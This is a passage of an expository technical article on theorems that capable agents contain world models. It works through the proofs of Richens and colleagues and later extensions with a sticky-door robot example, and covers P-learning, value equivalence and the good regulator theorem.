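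Two numbers describe how capable the agent is. The *goal depth* n is the largest number of sub-goals it must be able to achieve one after another. The *failure rate* δ limits how far it may fall short of the best possible policy. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable probability. With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed with probability at least 0.72 where 0.8 is possible, and at least 0.0009 where 0.001 is possible.

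### How accurate the world model is

Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy determines an estimate of P whose error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.42 ÷ 90) ≈ 0.07. The table gives the bound for other agents at the same P.

| Goal depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
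|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must contain an accurate model if it keeps to that rate on deep enough goals.

The bound is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, a transition with probability 0.001 has an error bound of about 0.005, five times the probability itself. Such an agent may therefore know nothing about a one-in-a-thousand accident. Richens and colleagues take this to suggest that imperfect agents need only a sparse model covering the more common transitions.

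### The proof by counting

The proof offers the robot a series of choices, much as someone might find out what a friend thinks of a horse's chances by offering different bets. The robot starts in the hall, where neither pushing nor waiting has any effect. For some number k, its goal is to do one of the following:

- push now, and then have at most k of its next N pushes at the door lead into the office;
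- wait now, and then have more than k of its next N pushes at the door lead into the office.

The first action commits the robot to one half of the goal. Each push at the door adds two sub-goals, one for making the push and one for its result, so N pushes plus the first action give the goal a depth of 2N + 1.

With N = 10 and P = 0.3, the probabilities are as follows:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best first action |
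|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Wait |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Wait |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Wait |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Push |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Push |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Push |

An optimal robot switches from waiting to pushing at k = 3. Dividing 3 by the number of pushes, 10, gives an estimate of 0.3 for P. This equals the true value only by luck, because an optimal robot would switch at the same point for any P between about 0.26 and 0.355. More pushes narrow this range.

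An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late. With δ = 0.5, it has to wait at k = 1. It may choose either action at k = 2, because 0.38 is more than half of 0.62, and also at k = 3. At k = 4 it has to push. It therefore first switches at k = 2, 3 or 4, which gives an estimate of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

The general bound follows from the same reasoning. Suppose the robot first chooses "at most k" when k = k*. Then the probability of k* or fewer successes must be at least (1 − δ) ÷ (2 − δ), which is 0.47 for δ = 0.1. The robot chose the other half at k* − 1, so the probability of k* or more successes must also be at least that high. This puts k* near the middle of the distribution and, by a version of Chebyshev's inequality, at most √(NP(1 − P) ÷ (1 − δ)) away from the average number of successes, NP. With 50 pushes, the average is 15 and the distance is at most 3.4. Dividing by 50 gives the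 bound of 0.07 again, because 50 pushes correspond to a depth of 101.

Repeating the questions for every state, action and next state gives the whole world model. The robot never has to carry out any of these goals, because the calculation uses only its first action for each one.

### Why the rest of the environment drops out

The probabilities in the table depend only on P, even if the way back to the door leads through a maze, because "eventually" sets no time limit. From every state, some series of actions has a chance of taking the robot to the door. If one attempt fails, the robot can try again from wherever it is, as often as necessary, so it gets back with probability 1.

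Richens and colleagues make this precise by imagining an extra action that takes the robot straight to the door. Adding an action can't lower the best achievable probability of success. With this one, the robot faces only N independent pushes, so its chances are the same as for N tosses of a biased coin. Without it, the robot can do just as well by walking back each time, however long that takes, so the best probability is the same in the real environment.

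If the robot could fall down the stairs on the way and never get back up, it might not get all N pushes, and its choice would depend on the risk of falling as well as on the door. The method therefore works only because the environment lets the robot retry the trip to the door without limit and the goal allows no retries at the door itself.

### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues consider agents that pursue only immediate goals, of the form "be in one of these states at the next step". They prove that even if such an agent is optimal for all of them, its policy doesn't narrow down any single transition probability in P, which could still be anything from 0 to 1.

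Suppose a robot has two buttons, and its goal is for a lamp to be on at the next step. It always presses the left button. If both buttons turn on the lamp with the same probability, pressing the left one is optimal whatever that probability is, so we can't infer the probability from the robot's choice. The general proof works the same way, because any set of choices is optimal in an environment where all actions have identical effects.

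The policy does reveal how the buttons rank. If an optimal robot presses the left button, that button must be at least as likely to turn on the lamp as the right one. If the buttons differ, the robot has to know which is more likely to work, but it doesn't need to know either probability.

A goal of depth 3 already reveals more. Suppose the robot can meet the goal either by pushing first and then succeeding once at the door, or by waiting first and then failing once. Its first action shows whether P is above or below one half.

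### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes per state. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions, with ten agents for each amount of training. To recover the model, they used simpler goals in which the agent chooses between consecutive successes and consecutive failures. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

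| Training steps | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 100 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduce the error, but hardly at all beyond a depth of 100. The remaining error probably comes from the agents, whose limited training left them with inaccurate estimates.

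None of the agents met the theorem's conditions. At every depth and amount of training, the failure rate was 1 on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the recovered model. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate as long as the agents did well on average.

A slight error can cause such complete failures. Suppose an agent believes that P is 0.3 when it is really 0.27, and must choose between 100 successes in a row and 338 failures in a row. By its own estimate the successes are slightly more likely, so it chooses them. In fact they are less than a billionth as likely as the failures.

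A more serious limitation of the experiment is that the agents were model-based, so they estimated the transition probabilities from their training and planned with them. The recovery method had no access to these estimates, so the test shows that it can extract a model from behaviour alone, but not that agents trained without a model contain one. Richens and colleagues suggest applying the method to trained agents that follow LTL formulas, such as DeepLTL, which would be a better test of that claim.

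### Agents that toss coins or can't see

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that a robot cannot avoid revealing information by choosing at random if δ is below 1/2.

A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between the two halves of the goal succeeds with probability 0.5 whatever k is, because the probabilities of the two halves add up to 1. This is always at least half of the best possible probability, so the robot meets the standard for δ = 0.5 while knowing nothing about the door. It fails the standard for δ = 0.2. At k = 1, where the two halves have probabilities of 0.15 and 0.85, that standard requires the robot to wait at least 76% of the time. An observer can therefore look for the point where a robot that meets it switches from mostly waiting to mostly pushing, although this requires knowing the probabilities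 with which the robot chooses its first action.

With N pushes, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P)L ÷ N) + 2L ÷ (3N) + 1 ÷ N, where L = ln(2(1 − δ) ÷ (1 − 2δ)).

For P = 0.3, N = 50 and δ = 0.1, this comes to 0.11, compared with 0.07 for a deterministic agent.

Cifuentes also shows that the result still holds if the agent can't fully observe its environment. Suppose the robot has no working sensors and moves at random. It will eventually stand at the door and push, and each such push still succeeds with probability 0.3. After the first action, moving at random is as good as any other policy for these goals. But an optimal robot must still choose the right first action, so its policy contains P even though it can never see whether a door has opened.

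The oddity arises because the goals refer to the true state of the world, so the robot can achieve one without finding out that it has done so. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, a robot without sensors could be optimal and know nothing about P. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might fail if delay were penalised, since moving at random would no longer be optimal.

### Shorter goals and a faster rate

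The counting goals are very long when written out, because each goal joins a separate sequence for every possible order of success and failure. Ten pushes have 1,024 possible orders, and 50 pushes have about 10¹⁵.

Cifuentes needs only goals that join two sequences, r successes in a row or s failures in a row. The probabilities of these sequences are Pʳ and (1 − P)ˢ. With P = 0.3, an optimal robot prefers three failures (0.343) to one success (0.3), but prefers one success to four failures (0.240). These two choices place P between 0.276 and 0.318, and the deeper of the two goals has a depth of only 9. The simplified method in Richens and colleagues' experiment already used goals of this kind, though they gave it a weaker guarantee. Cifuentes proves that the error shrinks in proportion to (log n) ÷ n for deterministic agents with δ below 1/2, which is faster than the 1 ÷ √n of the general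 bound.

The disadvantage is that long rows almost never happen. Refining the estimate might require making the robot choose between 15 successes in a row and 50 failures in a row, whose probabilities are about 1.4 and 1.8 in 100 million. Nobody could check by trial whether the robot is good at such goals, because it would fail almost every time either way. With the counting goals, an optimal robot succeeds at least half the time.

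### Would a capable agent be good at these goals?

The proof uses goals that no office needs a robot to achieve, such as having at most three of its next ten pushes succeed. Cifuentes observes that these goals depend on little in the world besides the one probability being measured, so the only reasoning they require is the arithmetic needed to choose the first action. An agent that is very bad at this arithmetic could still be excellent at fetching parcels.

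Ordinary goals reveal much less. The parcel robot takes the safe detour to the shelf whether the risk of a fall in the passage is 10% or 0.001%, so its choice shows only that there is some risk. Measuring the risk requires varying the alternative in small steps until the robot's choice changes, as the counting goals do.

The proof by Richens and colleagues requires competence at only about N goals for each transition, not at every goal of depth n. They think that many other sets of tasks would also suffice, but nobody has yet shown that a set of everyday tasks would.

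The required failure rate is a separate problem. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent cannot keep to a fixed failure rate below 1 on goals of every depth if its policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state and the goal. For example, if a robot does a job with 90% of the best possible probability of success, it will do it 50 times in a row with only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% of the best possible probability. The earlier theorem still holds for any fixed depth, but a real agent's failure rate will rise as the goals get deeper, so we can't assume that its world model becomes ever more accurate.

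Lu and colleagues therefore ask for competence only on goals that isolate a single transition. Their goals compare neighbouring counts. With ten pushes and P = 0.3, exactly three successes (0.267) are more likely than exactly two (0.233) or exactly four (0.200). An optimal robot's preferences place P between 3/11 and 4/11, and the estimate is the midpoint, 0.318. For an agent with failure rate δ, the error is at most

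1 ÷ (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) ÷ (1 − 2δ).

At n = 100, the reported average bound is 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the bound of Richens and colleagues. But the newer bound's second term doesn't shrink as n grows, because neighbouring counts become almost equally likely and a slightly careless agent can confuse many of them. With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the older bound is better beyond a depth of about 630.

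Their method also requires the true value of P, or a good estimate of it, to decide whether to certify that the agent knows a transition. It can therefore be used to audit an agent in a simulator, but not to learn about an unknown world. In their tests, certified transitions had much smaller errors than the others. This is partly because the method certifies a transition only if the true probability falls within the range that the agent's choices imply.

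But the recovered values of P are informative only if we already know from an outside check that the agent is good at the goals. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, there is always a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks competent. For example, if a robot began every counting goal by pushing, the recovery method would give P = 0 for every transition, as if the robot's actions never had any effect.

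### A model that nobody uses

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model. It doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or that the agent knows anything in a deeper sense.

A look-up table illustrates the gap. The post *what environment properties select agents for world modeling* contrasts agents that model their environment with "glorified look-up tables", whose whole policy is loaded before they start. For the door, such a table might list "wait" for k = 0, 1 and 2, and "push" for k ≥ 3. Although the table doesn't calculate anything, a reader can infer P ≈ 0.3 from it, just as they can work out a town's latitude from a printed table of its sunrise times, which doesn't calculate anything either.

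The usual reply is that such a table would be far too large. According to Cifuentes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so an agent of realistic size that is good at all of them must work out its answers from something more compact. An agent could store only the value of k at which it switches for each transition, but those values would themselves encode the transition probabilities. This reply is plausible, but it relies on an assumption about the agent's size that isn't in the theorem. It is also weaker for agents that are good only at the few goals used in the proof, because a modest table could hold the answers to those.

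Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) published *General agents need world models* in the conference proceedings, but the title of the fuller version has "contain" in place of "need". "Contain" is the safer word because the proof concerns the information in the policy, not how the agent produces it.

The result also differs from older theorems that attribute beliefs to an agent. Savage showed in the 1950s that if someone's choices are consistent enough, we can describe them as maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs, which may be wrong. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds in the real environment, rather than that its choices are consistent, so the probabilities they recover must be close to the true ones. If we assume instead that the agent does well according to its own world model, the same method recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate.

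An agent needs more knowledge to cope with new environments than with new goals, because even an exact world model leaves out some causal knowledge. Suppose the lights and the heating in an office always come on at the same step. The transition probabilities don't show whether the light switch triggers the heating or the thermostat triggers the lights, and a robot can achieve every goal in this office without knowing. But if an electrician cuts one of the wires, the robot needs to know which device triggers the other. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model.

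The bets might not require temporal logic, since a designer could also offer them as rewards. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much an optimal policy for a single reward function reveals about its environment.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby made a similar claim in their 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. Their theorem influenced control theory and cognitive science, but it proves much less than the paper's title suggests.

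*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that Conant and Ashby's theorem covers only good regulators that are not what they call "unnecessarily complex". *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) mentions critics who also find the definitions of "model" and "good" too loose. According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby show only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible has a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby then interpret this policy as a model, but it could assign the same action to every state and so contain no information about the environment.

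Virgo and colleagues repair the theorem by changing what counts as a model. They prove, for deterministic systems, that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. These beliefs depend partly on the observer's interpretation, so another observer might attribute different ones. They can also be trivial. If a robot's only task is to stay in the hall and it does so by never moving, an observer can interpret it as having a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues use this to explain how many simple machines do their jobs with no apparent model.

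Richens and colleagues avoid trivial models by requiring the agent to handle many goals that call for different actions. A robot that always begins by waiting could be a perfect regulator in some environment, but it fails the counting test because, at k = 10, waiting commits it to more than ten successes in ten pushes, which is impossible.

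## What must a reward maximiser know about its world?

A reward maximiser with a single reward function can choose optimally while knowing very little about its world. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 when it arrives at the office, which ends the job. With a discount factor γ, an action that takes it to a square d steps from the office is worth γᵈ. At a junction, the action "left" leads to the kitchen or the copy room, both three steps from the office. If γ = 0.9, "left" is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 whether it leads to the kitchen, to the copy room, or to one of them at random. So the robot can have the exact value of every action, and choose optimally, without knowing which room "left" leads to. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) uses a maze of this kind to show that the values for one goal may not determine the transition probabilities.

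The robot's choices contain even less information than its values. On a floor with 100 squares, a policy that depends only on the square assigns one of four actions to each square, which takes at most 200 bits. The transition probabilities for the same floor fill a table of 40,000 numbers.

### Value equivalence

Grimm and colleagues (2020) generalise this in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Given a policy and a function that scores each state, the *Bellman update* of a state is the expected reward for the next step under that policy, plus γ times the expected score of the next state. Two models of an environment are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. If the only function is the value for the office job, a model with the kitchen on the left is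 equivalent to one with the copy room there.

Adding policies and functions leaves fewer equivalent models, and Grimm and colleagues prove that with enough of them only the true model remains. For example, a function might score the kitchen 1 and every other state 0. For a policy that goes left at the junction, the expected score of the next state is then the probability of arriving in the kitchen, so two models that give different probabilities are no longer equivalent. With one such function for every state, and policies that between them try every action, no two different models are equivalent.

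Grimm and colleagues present value equivalence as an opportunity for an agent with limited memory to model only the parts of the world that affect its values. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that models learned this way can outperform conventionally learned models of the same capacity. Letcher and colleagues say that MuZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess, also learns a value-equivalent model.

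### Recovering the world from an agent's values

A second goal gives the robot a reward of 1 for arriving in the kitchen. The copy room is two steps from the kitchen, so for this goal "left" is worth 1 if it leads to the kitchen and 0.81 if it leads to the copy room. If "left" leads to the kitchen with probability p, its value is p + 0.81(1 − p). A value of 0.867 therefore means that p = (0.867 − 0.81) ÷ 0.19 = 0.3, whereas the office goal alone was consistent with any value of p.

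Letcher and colleagues generalise this calculation. For a goal g, let m(s′, g) be the reward for arriving in state s′ plus γ times the value of carrying on from there. The value of taking action a in state s is then

Q(s, a, g) = the sum over all next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′, g).

They assume that an observer can read all the agent's values and knows its policy and reward function for each goal. The only unknowns are then the probabilities P, and each goal gives one linear equation in them. We can arrange the numbers m(s′, g) in a matrix with a row for each goal and a column for each state. The equations have exactly one solution if no column is a weighted sum of the others.

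An environment with chance can require about as many goals as it has states. That many goals are enough for almost every choice of reward functions. Letcher and colleagues construct an exception with three states and three goals, where the method fails at γ = 1/√2 but works at every other discount factor. Fewer goals are enough if each action can lead to at most N states, namely N − 1 if the observer knows which states these are and 2N − 1 if not. The junction had two possible next states, so the kitchen goal alone was enough.

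If nothing depends on chance, a single goal is enough for almost every reward function, because the observer only has to find the one state whose m matches the action's value. The office reward is an exception because the kitchen and the copy room tie. A penalty of 0.01 for entering the kitchen breaks the tie, since "left" is then worth 0.719 if it leads to the kitchen and 0.729 if it leads to the copy room.

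A unique solution may still be useless in practice. Suppose chance decides between the two rooms and the agent's estimate of the value of "left" is off by 0.002. This error changes the recovered p by about 0.01 with the kitchen goal, but by 0.2 with the office goal and its small penalty.

More discount factors or policies for the same goal can't always replace more goals. Suppose an action leads to one of three rooms that the robot can never leave, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 per step. If the action always leads to the room with reward 1, the robot averages 1 per step, as it does if the action leads to each of the other two rooms half the time. The action has the same value in both cases, whatever the discount factor and whatever the robot does in the rooms. Changing the three rewards doesn't help, because there are three unknown probabilities and only two equations, one for their sum and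 one for the average reward. Letcher and colleagues use a similar environment to prove that the values for a single reward function sometimes can't determine P, even when they are known for all policies and discount factors.

### What the experiments recovered

Letcher and colleagues extract a model from a trained agent using *P-learning*, a reversed form of Q-learning. Q-learning adjusts the values until they fit the environment, whereas P-learning keeps the agent's values fixed and adjusts a candidate model until the equation above holds. If several models fit, the result depends on the initial guess.

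The first test environment was FourRooms, a grid with 68 open squares. In the windy version, the agent moves in the chosen direction half the time and is otherwise blown to one side. In the teleporting version, four squares send it to a random square in the opposite room. Each extracted model was tested by using it to plan for two goals that the agent had never trained on.

| Version | Training goals | Return on the two new goals |
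|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The result for the teleporting version is better than the theory guarantees, since the theorem requires 68 goals. The extraction method had extra information in the other two versions. In the deterministic one, every square had its own random penalty between 0 and 1, so the single goal was much more detailed than "reach this square". In the windy one, the method started with the constraint that the robot could only stay where it was or move to a neighbouring square.

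In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, the agent trained on four goals, each a position for the fingertip. Its value estimates were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model had an error of only 0.00012. One possible reason is that P-learning depends on the relationship between the values of successive states. If every value were half its correct size, the equation relating them would still hold wherever there is no reward. The low error may also be partly due to the extraction network, which starts by predicting that almost nothing moves within a step. Planning is therefore the more convincing test. Policies trained entirely inside the extracted model were nearly optimal at reaching a point twice as far out, a particular pair of joint angles, or a particular pair of velocities, although no training goal involved angles or velocities.

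Letcher and colleagues also trained networks of 42 sizes on Reacher. The rank correlation between an agent's return and the error of its extracted model was −0.98, so agents with higher returns had more accurate models.

Letcher and colleagues trained two agents in MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They trained one on four positions and the other on four velocities. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. They conclude that agents with very different goals can encode nearly the same model. But the errors the agents share could also come from the extraction method, which was the same for both.

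These results rely on much more than the agent's behaviour. If a robot gets a reward of 1 for entering the office at the next step and nothing afterwards, its value for pushing the sticky door from the previous section is 0.3, which is the transition probability. Unlike P-learning, the method of Richens and colleagues also applies to agents that store no values, because it uses only whether the robot pushes or waits.

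### Putting a price on a transition

With the right rewards, a single choice can also give information about P, the probability that the sticky door opens when pushed. A robot at the door receives a reward of 1 if it pushes and gets into the office, 0 if it pushes and doesn't get in, and a fixed reward c if it waits. It receives no reward after that. The expected rewards for pushing and waiting are P and c, so a reward maximiser pushes if P is above c and waits if P is below c.

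The designer can now vary c. With P = 0.3, the robot waits at c = 0.5, pushes at 0.25, waits at 0.375, waits at 0.3125 and pushes at 0.28125. These five choices place P between 0.281 and 0.3125. Each trial halves the range, so ten trials narrow it to a width of about 0.001. The discount factor makes no difference, because both actions yield their reward at the same step.

The estimate is less precise if the robot is imperfect. If its expected reward is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, it must push when c is below (1 − δ)P and wait when c is above P ÷ (1 − δ). For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, it switches between 0.27 and 0.33. For P = 0.001, it switches between 0.0009 and 0.0011, a far tighter range than the LTL theorem's bound gives for rare events at a goal depth of 101. But with δ = 0.5 and P = 0.3, the range is 0.15 to 0.6, and further questions will not narrow it, whereas deeper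 LTL goals narrow the estimate for any failure rate below 1.

Immediate LTL goals can't include an adjustable threshold for the chance of success. Under the goal "be in the office at the next step", the robot compares its chance of getting in by pushing with its chance of getting in by waiting. The environment fixes both chances, so the designer has nothing to vary. The designer could install a lamp that comes on with a known probability c whenever the robot waits, and ask for "in the office or lamp on". This changes the world as well as the goal, as did the coin used to rank three plans with a formula. The counting goals in the LTL theorem don't need an added device because they use repeated pushes on the door. Asking whether more than k of N pushes will succeed is roughly like setting a threshold of k/N for the chance that one push succeeds.

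An agent's optimal actions reveal more about its world under some forms of reward function than others. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, considers an observer who sees only the agent's optimal actions for every reward function of a given form. When rewards may depend on the state, the action and the next state, as in the door example, the optimal actions determine the transition probabilities of every state that has at least two actions. When rewards depend only on the state and the action, the optimal actions show how much better one action is than another if the same policy follows both, but they don't determine the transition probabilities. When rewards depend only on the state, the optimal actions reveal even less.

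When two buttons have identical effects and the reward depends only on the current state and the button pressed, the best button is always the one with the larger immediate reward, whatever those effects are. If pressing the left button is instead rewarded only when the lamp comes on, and the right button earns a fixed reward, the best choice depends on how likely the lamp is to come on and so gives information about that probability.

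### Bets and beliefs

Varying the price amounts to offering the robot a series of bets. If we assume only that its choices are consistent, as Savage's theorem does, we can infer its beliefs from those choices, but the beliefs may be false.

Suppose the robot believes that the door opens with probability 0.6, when the true probability is 0.3. It switches from pushing to waiting when the reward for waiting, c, reaches 0.6. Its choices are consistent, so an observer who checks only for consistency will infer a probability of 0.6. But at c = 0.5 the robot pushes and earns 0.3 on average, when waiting would have earned 0.5. That is 40% less than the best policy earns, so requiring a failure rate of at most 0.1 would exclude this robot.

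Richens and colleagues add that Savage's theorem may assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random and needn't have learned anything. The theorem also requires a preference order over all available actions, but a policy shows only the action the agent takes.

### The LTL theorem restated in rewards

The proof of the LTL theorem uses hardly any of the features that distinguish LTL from rewards. Any trajectory that satisfies one of the proof's goals does so after finitely many steps. For the counting goals, this happens when the robot has seen the result of its last push. A reward machine can give a reward of 1 at that moment and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, the return is 1 if the trajectory satisfies the goal and 0 if it doesn't, so every policy's expected return equals its probability of satisfying the goal. An agent with a given failure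 rate on the formulas therefore has the same failure rate on these rewards. The observer can ask the same questions about the agent's first action and gets the same error bound.

To assign the rewards, the machine has to store the first action, the number of pushes and the number of successes. For 50 pushes this takes about 2,550 memory states, far fewer than the roughly 10¹⁵ sequences in the written-out formula.

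The absence of discounting is essential. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and the robot needs five steps to walk back from the office to the door. A failed push leaves it at the door, but each success before the last push costs five extra steps and multiplies the final reward by 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. With ten pushes and P = 0.3, an optimal robot now switches at k = 2 instead of k = 3, so the observer's estimate is 0.2. More pushes don't correct this. The estimate settles near

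(0.3 × 0.59) ÷ (0.3 × 0.59 + 0.7) ≈ 0.20.

An observer must know how long the walk takes to correct for the delay, so the calculation now depends on the rest of the environment. The price at the door avoids this problem because both payments come at the same time.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also uses no formulas and defines the counting goals directly as bets on an event. The result requires only that the agent do well on average over all transitions and all values of k, so it can cover agents that fail completely on some goals, like those in the experiment by Richens and colleagues.

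Nayebi's proof starts from how much a wrong bet lowers a robot's chance of success. If one side of the bet wins with probability 0.85 and the other with 0.15, a robot that picks the wrong side a fifth of the time succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.71, which is 16% below the best possible. When the sides are nearly equally likely to win, picking the wrong one makes almost no difference. A robot with a low average failure rate must therefore get most of the lopsided bets right, even if it chooses at random between actions, and those bets are enough to estimate P.

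However, Nayebi's bound on the average error can be too weak to be informative. It never falls below the average failure rate, however many pushes the goals contain. In an environment with 100 states, the probabilities of all possible next states average 0.01, so guessing 0 for every transition, which requires no knowledge of the environment, gives an average error of 0.01. If the average failure rate is 0.02, the theorem therefore guarantees less accuracy than this guess achieves.

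Other extensions, including Cifuentes's at Dovetail Research, still use linear temporal logic. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) calls its tasks "goals" and "rewards" interchangeably, but builds them from the operators F and X. It shows that an agent competent over a distribution of such tasks encodes a partial world model.

### Which goals require a world model?

The restatement suggests that an agent needs a world model because it has many different goals, and that it matters little whether those goals are expressed in LTL or as rewards. An agent with a single goal of either kind can leave most of its environment unmodelled. A robot that pursues only F office ("eventually reach the office") no more needs to know what is behind the left-hand door than the reward maximiser at the start of this section does.

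An agent can be optimal for a wide variety of goals and still know nothing about its world. In a finite environment where every state is reachable from every other, a robot that picks its actions at random will visit every state infinitely often with probability 1. It therefore satisfies F p and G F p for every proposition p that is true in at least one state, so it is optimal for all of these goals together. Similarly, an agent can be optimal for every immediate LTL goal without revealing any transition probabilities.

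The choice of goal language does matter in the first of these cases. If the robot gets a discounted reward for reaching each place, moving at random is a poor policy because it takes too long. Doing well on the same list of places then requires much more knowledge of the world. According to Letcher and colleagues, an agent's values for reaching each state almost always determine the whole environment.

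The agent needs goals that make it weigh each transition against something the designer can vary in small increments. Rewards can do this in one step, because the designer can adjust their size, whereas LTL goals need a long series of repeated attempts. Nayebi makes the related point that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish situations its goals never test.

### Changes to the environment

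A designer can also keep the goal, such as a reward function, fixed and change the world. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies this setting. The previous section mentioned its result on causal models.

Suppose a robot is in the office where the lights and the heating always come on together. It gets a reward of 1 if it stays and the office is warm, or a guaranteed 0.5 if it goes to the café. If somebody disables the lights and tells the robot, it should leave if the lights trigger the heating, because the office will be cold, but stay if the heating triggers the lights, because the office will still be warm. A robot that reliably makes the right choice must have information about which device triggers the other.

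Another kind of causal question remains open even for an agent that knows all the transition probabilities exactly. Nayebi distinguishes predicting the effect of an action from answering a *counterfactual* question, which asks what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently. Suppose each of two buttons turns on a lamp with probability 0.5. In one world, a hidden coin decides each time whether both buttons work or neither does. In another, the coin decides which button works. A robot that presses one button at a time sees the same probabilities in both worlds and can place every bet correctly. If it presses the left button and the lamp stays off, the right button would also have failed in the first world but would have worked in the second.
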